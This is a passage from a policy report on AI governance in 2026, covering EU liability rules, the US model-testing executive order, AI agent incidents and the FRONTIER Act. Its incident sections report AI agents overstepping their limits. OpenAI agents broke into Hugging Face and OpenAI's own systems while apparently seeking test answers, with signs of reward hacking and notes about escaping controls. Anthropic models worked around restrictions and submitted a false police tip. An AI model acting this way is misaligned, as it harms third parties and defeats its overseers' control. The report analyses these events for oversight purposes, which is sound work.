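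Civil society groups saw the delay as a retreat from protecting fundamental rights. It leaves people without the new protections if an AI system wrongly rejects their job or loan application before the end of 2027. It also penalises companies that spent money preparing on time, and gives the others reason to think that lobbying may work better than compliance.

The missing standards were a good reason for some delay, though companies could have met basic duties, such as keeping records, without them. Legislators also used the Omnibus to add a ban, listed in the European Commission's *AI Act*, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect in December 2026.

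The changes may also stretch the AI Office. As proposed, the Omnibus made it the only supervisor of AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and of AI within the largest online platforms. Christoph warns that this adds to the work of an office already short of staff.

### Why the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed two liability laws in September 2022. One, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing under national negligence rules. If a victim proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. The company could have rebutted this presumption. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

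The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive because it foresaw no agreement. Business groups and some governments thought the AI Act and the revised product liability rules were already sufficient. The Commission made the announcement as US Vice President JD Vance criticised European technology regulation at a summit in Paris, but Virkkunen denied that American pressure was the reason and said the Commission wanted to reduce the burden on companies.

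Voss, who was steering the directive through Parliament, opposed the withdrawal. According to Uuk's October newsletter, he was still complaining in autumn 2026 that the Commission had neglected AI liability, and other members had proposed adding liability provisions to fill gaps in the AI Act. For now, each country's negligence law decides these claims, so the same accident could have different results in Lisbon and Warsaw.

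### What the revised Product Liability Directive changes

The EU's first product liability directive, from 1985, made manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even without proof of carelessness, but it did not clearly cover software. The revised directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems used over the internet. OpenAI therefore could not avoid product liability rules in Europe by calling ChatGPT a service, as it hopes to do in California. But the directive does not treat information itself as a product, so courts may still have to separate a chatbot's design from the content of its answers, as the judge did in *Garcia*.

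Victims must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link. Under the new rules, however, if they present enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The power to order disclosure is a large change in countries where courts have no equivalent of American discovery.

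The court must also presume a defect if the product failed to meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove the case even after disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the victim shows that whatever is presumed is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Consumer groups had wanted companies to carry the whole burden of proof, while industry groups argued that the presumptions came close to that already.

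The types of harm matter as much as the burden of proof:

| Example | Could the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Defective medical software injures a patient | Yes |
| A defective chatbot causes a medically recognised mental illness | Yes |
| A worm written by a defective model destroys a family's files | Yes, for data not used for professional purposes |
| A thief uses a model to empty someone's bank account | No, because the loss is purely financial |
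| An AI agent breaks into a company's servers | No, because only people can claim |

In the worm example, the criminal's involvement would not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect in the model also caused the damage. The family would still have to trace the worm to the model and show that the model was defective. Consumer organisations can bring one case for many victims, which helps when each has lost little.

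The directive imposes strict liability, but a company can avoid paying if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Countries may limit this defence. Weil worries most about models that misbehave in ways nobody could predict, and their developers would probably rely on it. The directive also provides only compensation, not the punitive damages he proposes. However, it removes the option countries had under the 1985 law to cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical products at about €70 million.

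The directive could complement the AI Office's work. If the Office found that a developer had broken the AI Act, victims could use the finding as evidence. Courts might also presume that the product was defective, but they have yet to decide whether the Act's duties for general-purpose models count as mandatory product safety rules.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim cannot sue a company under the directive itself. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so someone injured by an older model in 2027 may have to rely on the 1985 rules, unless the developer has since changed the model so substantially that it counts as a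 new product.

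## US federal model testing and the AI agent incidents of 2026

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Office. Congress has not given any agency power to approve or withdraw frontier models, so the executive branch has built a testing system without a statute. The system depends on an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and on developers' willingness to cooperate. A month later, AI agents from one of those developers broke into another company.

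### Executive Order 14409

The order's testing provisions deal with one danger, AI models that are good at breaking into computers. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The process has four steps:

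1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of cyber capability, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
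4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen their defences before others get it.

This review would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

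The order calls the arrangement voluntary and says nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It specifies no penalty for refusing to take part and no consequence if a model does badly in the tests. Developers cannot use the order to sue the government over an unfair decision, and the testing provisions do not require anyone to report the results to Congress or the public.

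The agencies designed all this within their 60-day deadline, far faster than California or the EU made their rules. But a president can cancel an order as quickly as he can sign one. Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety on 20 January 2025.

The Congressional Research Service also warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the threshold is too narrow or the review is too short. A federal store of sensitive details about models could attract hackers.

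### Voluntary review or licensing?

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the system "de facto" licensing. Dean Ball, the AI policy writer, made a similar argument in June in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). When Trump signed the order, Ball predicted that it would work as compulsory approval, and he thought two later events had proved him right. First, the administration cut off public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model at the time, because of security fears. Then OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

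The order gives the government no power to do either of these things, so the pressure must have come from elsewhere. The source matters little to developers, because a company that has seen the government shut off a competitor's model has a strong reason to volunteer its own for testing.

Calling the review "licensing" is still generous, because applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, get a decision with reasons and appeal against it. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and the courts. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the review to work as a classified intelligence function, because the NSA's director, rather than a civilian agency, decides which models it covers.

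*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation came to consider his improvised restrictions worse than anything Biden had proposed. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer said the administration's first priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic", and worried about the treatment of companies that were out of political favour. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that the administration's concerns extended beyond Anthropic. But the tests and the threshold are secret, so anyone outside the government would struggle to show that it treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike.

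A court could review a restriction if someone challenged it. Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, says the most important legal questions in AI now concern the First Amendment, including whether creating and using frontier models is protected expression. The judge in *Garcia* left a version of that question open. Ball also asks who, apart from the developers, would have standing to sue. The developers have the clearest claim, but they need the government's goodwill for their next release. Judges are also often reluctant to overrule officials on national security.

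### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the details of the voluntary scheme were final but would not describe them (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Officials discussed it with leading technology companies the next day.

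After that meeting, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt cheaper open models, whose weights anyone can download. The exemption would spare researchers and small companies a burden, but if a cheap model turned out to be good at hacking, nobody could withdraw it once people had downloaded it. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell what counts as cheap or whether a very capable model would lose the exemption.

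In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a group of more than 25 organisations from the left and right that asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had shown the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The organisations argued that this favoured the biggest laboratories. A start-up hoping to build a frontier model cannot easily prepare for a review when only its larger competitors have read the rules.

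The White House had not released the framework when Conner wrote on 13 October. Conner's open questions include which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had already tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although those companies gain early access to the most advanced models. A rejected bank could not tell whether it had failed a security check or lacked the right connections.

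The Federation proposes a check that would keep the tests secret. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the standards. They already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers. The agencies would keep the final decision, and a civilian standards agency would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The Federation considers the extra time and money manageable. One weakness is that the centres rely on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the developers.

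### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and the Trump administration renamed it that June.

Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers. The government and the developer could therefore learn of a worrying result without the model's users finding out.

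Executive Order 14409 does not mention the Center. The agencies that design the tests must consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but the NSA does not have to consult NIST when it sets the threshold. The bodies it must consult include the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks.

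Agencies' access to models has also been uneven. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing institute could at one point use Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back because of its hacking abilities, but CISA could not. CISA is responsible for defending civilian networks, so it was unable to test a model that might be used to attack them. Such gaps can arise when agencies negotiate for access, and several bills would instead establish federal testing in law.

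On 4 October, Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Intelligence officials now lead both the task force and the decision on which models need review. They know a great deal about hostile governments and hackers but have less experience explaining their decisions to the public, which is a large part of a civilian regulator's work.

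### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, and the agents were apparently looking for the test answers. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. One agent had been inside Hugging Face's system for about two and a half days before that.

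Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call allowed the test to continue. The attack on Hugging Face began twelve days later. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

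They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets. Some of this happened on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack on its network. OpenAI's report also found that training may have encouraged the behaviour, because models had sometimes earned rewards for succeeding by unintended methods.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. OpenAI (2026) said its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. Both could be true, since OpenAI gave no date for its discovery. OpenAI also said Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack when the two companies' security teams made contact. In a letter of 31 July, House Homeland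 Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time".

The victim, Hugging Face, seems to have alerted the authorities first. It said it had reported the attack to law enforcement, but The National (2026) could not establish whether the developer, OpenAI, had told federal officials. The president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed by 23 July, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

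The public learned the facts in stages. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without naming OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said OpenAI should share far more so that others could learn from the incident. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its agents had also used accounts on four other services. By the next day, Hugging Face had published an in-depth report, while OpenAI had offered "7 bullets", according to the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The missed warnings became public only with the August report.

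On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama sent a subpoena later that month. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (ABC News, 2026) describes separate requests from senators from both parties.

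The executive order would probably not have prevented the break-in even with full cooperation. It provides 30 days of access before a developer releases a model to trusted partners. OpenAI said that one of the two models involved was a research prototype it never intended to release, and identified that prototype in its technical report as the main driver of the attack. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The government's reported request in June had restricted which customers could use GPT-5.6, but did not stop OpenAI from testing it internally with fewer safeguards.

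Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, draw the same lesson for the state laws. Because developers will usually be the first to use their most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get, they want regular reports on models used only internally and an agency with the power to ask follow-up questions. They add that New York and Illinois define a reportable incident exactly as California does, so all three states' laws have the same gap.

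### What Anthropic disclosed

On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had also entered real companies' systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Meta disclosed a similar incident that summer.

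Anthropic found more cases by looking beyond its security tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which it published on 9 October, described unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

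In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it did little harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A more believable tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person in that time.

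Haiku is Anthropic's range of small, cheap models, and version 4.5 had been on sale since 2025, so a pre-release review of the most capable models would have missed it. The false tip depended less on the model's skill than on what Anthropic let it access and how closely people monitored it.

### Who knew, and what they could do

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's security tests | False police tip | What they could do |
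|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Hugging Face; OpenAI says its staff did too | Anthropic | Anthropic | Contain the damage and report it |
| When the developer knew | First alert on 27 June; knew of the attack by 21 July | By 30 July | After about two months | Stop the tests, warn victims and choose what to publish |
| When government knew | FBI reportedly before OpenAI noticed; White House by 23 July | By 30 July | After about two months | Investigate and subpoena records, or press a company to delay a release |
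| When the public knew | Attack on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 30 July | 9 October | Study what the companies published and ask for more |
| When a court knew | By 14 October, in state lawsuits | No known case | No known case | Order disclosure or changes, but only after someone sued |

The developer had the earliest chance to act in every case, and only the developer could have stopped the tests. Outsiders were most effective when a victim could investigate. Hugging Face had its own security staff and AI tools, so it could reconstruct the attack and publish an account that OpenAI had to answer. The Philadelphia police had no reason to suspect that one piece of spam came from an AI company's test.

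Federal prosecutors had limited options. The order tells the attorney general to prioritise computer crimes committed with AI, including those that use AI agents. But the main federal hacking offences require a defendant to act intentionally or knowingly, and no one had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face when they did so.

Hugging Face, the victim, was also unlikely to sue. It had costs to recover, but OpenAI had offered it access to restricted cyber models, and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its help. Companies that expect to keep working together may prefer a private arrangement to a trial, and the public would then not see the documents that discovery can produce. The attorneys general had no such relationship to protect, and California says its investigators learned of dozens of incidents that OpenAI had not made public.

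### The cryptography findings

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or describe the methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

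The NSA had already urged the most sensitive US networks on 2 December to "immediately accelerate" their own switch. The United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use but saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

The case for secrecy is strong here because replacing an encryption algorithm across thousands of organisations takes months or years, and anyone who learned the method in the meantime could use it against organisations that had not finished. Telling the government first gave the most sensitive networks a head start. A public trial or legislative hearing would have been a poor place to discuss the details.

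Secrecy also caused problems. Companies could not tell whether their own systems used the affected algorithms, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that a widely used standard in online finance was safe. The official statements could perhaps have included this without helping an attacker. People who knew which algorithms were weak also had information that was valuable to investors.

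Another difficulty is that the NSA both defends US communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it may sometimes benefit if others keep using weak encryption. Its warning of 2 December suggests that it put defence first here, and the British confirmation provided a second opinion. But Britain is a close intelligence partner, and its experts saw the evidence because Washington chose to show it to them.

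Developers had good reasons to disclose this discovery, since it showed how capable their models were and did not expose any failure by the companies. The false police tip did expose a failure, and it took months to become public. A government that relies on voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to learn more about what models can do than about developers' mistakes.

### What needs to stay secret

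Some parts of a testing scheme lose their value if the government publishes them. Developers could train a model to do well or badly on a known set of questions, and realistic hacking problems might help criminals. IAPS, a research group on AI policy, welcomed the order's classified benchmarks as part of the institutional groundwork needed for more capable models.

This reasoning does not cover the whole framework. The government could publish the deadlines, the exemption for open models, the criteria for trusted partners and the number of models it has reviewed without revealing any test question. Companies would then know how to prepare, and a rejected partner could check the decision against the criteria. Classified results could go to members of Congress with security clearances, but the current order would not require the NSA to share its results. The Atomic Energy Commission hid troubling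 results from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

Outside scrutiny also produces knowledge. Arnold and Llerena observe that academics, critics and employees of OpenAI and its rivals asked many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face attack. They could do this because OpenAI and Hugging Face had made some facts public. OpenAI also asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved and publish their findings. A classified review would have excluded most of these people.

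Delaying publication can resolve part of the conflict. OpenAI reported the software flaws to the vendor before it described the attack in detail, and it published its technical report about six weeks after the break-in ended. The cryptography findings will need a much longer delay, because the safe date depends on how quickly everyone else changes their encryption. The government could still set a date for reviewing what it can release, so that officials would have to justify keeping the rest secret.

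## Federal bills of 2026 that combine the three institutions

The FRONTIER Act, which members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026, would give all three institutions a part in governing frontier AI. Congress would set the developers' main duties. A new official in the Commerce Department would write detailed rules and license private safety inspectors. Courts would collect penalties and review emergency orders. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and one of its two lead authors was revising it.

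Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) names four more sponsors, for a total of three from each party. The bill grew out of a longer draft called the Great American AI Act, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered in June. Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft in response to comments.

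### Who is covered

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report risks from internal use |
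| Very large | Had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed independent verifier |

A developer enters an upper tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so a company that spent $8 billion on a model for its own research but sold almost nothing would not have to publish a framework. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defends the tiers as a way to spare start-ups. That is a good reason for the spending test, but a company that can spend billions hardly needs the revenue test to protect it as well.

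The compute threshold has the same weakness as California's, because equally capable models may need less computing power each year. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it.

### Frameworks and incident reports

A large developer's framework would cover much the same topics as one under California's SB 53, and would also have to explain how the developer decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. An outside auditor would check annually whether the developer had followed its framework. The developer could not make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

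The definition of a reportable incident is much wider than California's. It includes any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, even if nobody is hurt. A developer would have 72 hours to report, or 24 hours to alert the police if lives were in immediate danger. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the June draft allowed 15 days.

OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under this definition. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that the term did not cover the earlier warning, when agents used the internet without permission.

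### Licensed verifiers

The yearly auditor asks only whether a developer kept its own promises. A very large developer would also need an independent verifier to judge whether those promises were good enough. The process has several steps:

1. A private organisation applies to the Under Secretary for a licence, shows that it is independent of the AI industry and explains how it will test developers' safeguards.
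2. The developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.
3. The verifier reports at least every six months, sending its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will correct any faults, and the verifier has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy.

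The verifier must report again within seven days if new evidence overturns an earlier finding, and must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The government receives each report directly, so a developer could not hide an unfavorable one.

The bill's safety standard can let developers skip precautions worth far more than they cost. It accepts a developer's safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model meets the standard. The bill would not require the developer to take a $100 million precaution that halved the risk, even though it would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion. A court applying negligence law would probably find a developer careless for skipping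 it.

The July bill is also weak on enforcement. It penalises a developer for refusing access or failing to answer a report, but no clause directly penalises a developer that answers by declining to fix the fault. The government could issue an emergency order, but only if the danger were both catastrophic and imminent.

### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk much as California does. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last at most 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

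After that, the Secretary could issue a final order lasting 90 days and renew it based on new findings. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model off the market for more than six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. That would seriously harm the developer, but a dangerous model could do a great deal of damage if it were available during litigation.

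Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten years in prison. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would replace improvised restrictions, such as those the administration placed on Anthropic and OpenAI in June, with a process that includes written reasons, a hearing and an appeal. But an administration that gave a different reason, such as espionage, might still avoid the procedure.

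### Penalties, attorneys general and state laws

Most other violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day, so a developer that reported an incident 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. Either the U.S. Attorney General or any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports could sue for the money.

States could sue, but a state's case would stop if the federal government sued over the same violations, and it could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision. A weak federal settlement might therefore prevent a state from seeking more.

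In return for these federal duties, states would lose the power to impose their own rules on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI and protect children. Families could therefore continue to bring ordinary negligence and product liability claims like those in *Raine*.

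The July version displaces less state law than the June draft. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the June draft would also have blocked a California law on disclosing training data. But the June version would have expired after three years, while the July version has no end date.

The bill would also block state rules before their federal replacements were ready. If it became law on 1 March 2027, states would immediately have to stop enforcing their rules on safety frameworks, but developers would not need a federal framework until March 2028. They would not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one able to take on a client. If the first such licence came in January 2028, the duty would begin in January 2029. *What They're Saying*, a collection of mostly enthusiastic reactions published by Rep. Lori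 Trahan's office, includes a request from AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, to keep state laws in force until the federal ones are ready.

### Trading oversight for liability relief

The idea of pairing private or public certification with changes in liability is at least a decade old. In 2016, Scherer proposed a new federal agency that would certify AI systems as safe, though developers could still sell uncertified ones. Someone injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence. The makers and sellers of an uncertified system would be strictly liable, and a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. Developers would pay for certification to escape strict liability, and the agency would not need the power to ban anything. If the developer of a certified system could not pay all of a judgment, the victim could claim the rest from a public fund.

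Dean Ball proposed replacing the agency's examiners with private ones in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies, which would set safety standards and audit developers that volunteered. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could revoke the licence of any private body that ignored violations.

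The victim of a worm written by a certified model could still win under Scherer's scheme by proving ordinary carelessness, but that would not be enough under Ball's. Ball's scheme gives developers a stronger reason to volunteer, but the victim loses more if the certifier makes a mistake.

The FRONTIER Act makes certification compulsory for the largest developers, so it does not need to offer them relief from lawsuits. It protects the verifiers instead. After a catastrophe, nobody could sue a verifier unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations would risk bankruptcy to inspect another company's model. A verifier could not pay the damages from a catastrophe anyway, so losing its licence would be a greater threat than a lawsuit. The bill requires revocation if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards.

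### Can verifiers be independent of the developers who pay them?

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, wants a competitive market of verifiers. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that verifiers can adapt to new technology faster than fixed rules can. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also reward leniency, as it did when steamboat owners chose and paid their own boiler inspectors under the 1838 Act. If three verifiers served six developers, each would have about two clients, and losing one would cost it roughly half its income. The July bill does not stop a developer from replacing a verifier whose reports it dislikes.

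The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of such dependence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft on its behalf. The plane had new software that could repeatedly push its nose down if a single sensor was faulty. This software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes conflicts of interest among the employees who represented the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure.

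The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be in a better position, since they would work for separate organisations and report directly to the government. But they would still depend on what a developer showed them, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived even the FAA's own staff about the software. The bill sets penalties for withholding access or misrepresenting the response to a report. Congress's 2020 reform went further in one respect by giving the FAA a say over which individual employees could act on the agency's behalf.

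How verifiers are paid can change what they report. In Gujarat, India, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

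The same payment system could work for frontier AI, although judging a model is much harder than measuring smoke. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund AI evaluators, because companies now choose their own outside evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, report every year on whether verifiers were independent. Developers might rely on verifiers for months before a report found that they weren't independent.

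### What courts could do to a new agency

Courts would have substantial influence over any agency that Congress created. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though Congress can still expressly leave some choices to an agency.

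If the Under Secretary issued a rule classifying every unauthorised use of the internet by an AI agent as a "loss of control", for example, a developer could ask a judge to reject that reading. A rule lowering the compute threshold would almost certainly fail, because the bill only allows increases. Congress could avoid these disputes by covering near misses in the statute and allowing the threshold to be lowered as well as raised.

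A related principle, the major questions doctrine, requires clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. The Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan for shifting electricity generation away from coal. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power should survive this test because the bill states it plainly. An agency's attempt to turn the rules on safety frameworks into a general licensing system would be much more likely to fail.

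The bill also leaves civil penalties to the courts. This is sensible after *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud.

Making an agency independent of the president would be harder. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the single director of a powerful agency from dismissal. Multi-member commissions had relied on a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. But in September 2025, the Court let President Trump remove Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission while her case continued, and agreed to consider whether to overrule that precedent.

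The FRONTIER Act does not depend on such protection. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and the president can dismiss the Secretary. The officials would therefore answer to an elected president, but they could also go easy on companies that the president favoured. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, so it would face a milder form of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict. Reports would also go to state attorneys general, who do not answer to the president, and this would provide some protection.

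### The critics and the November revision

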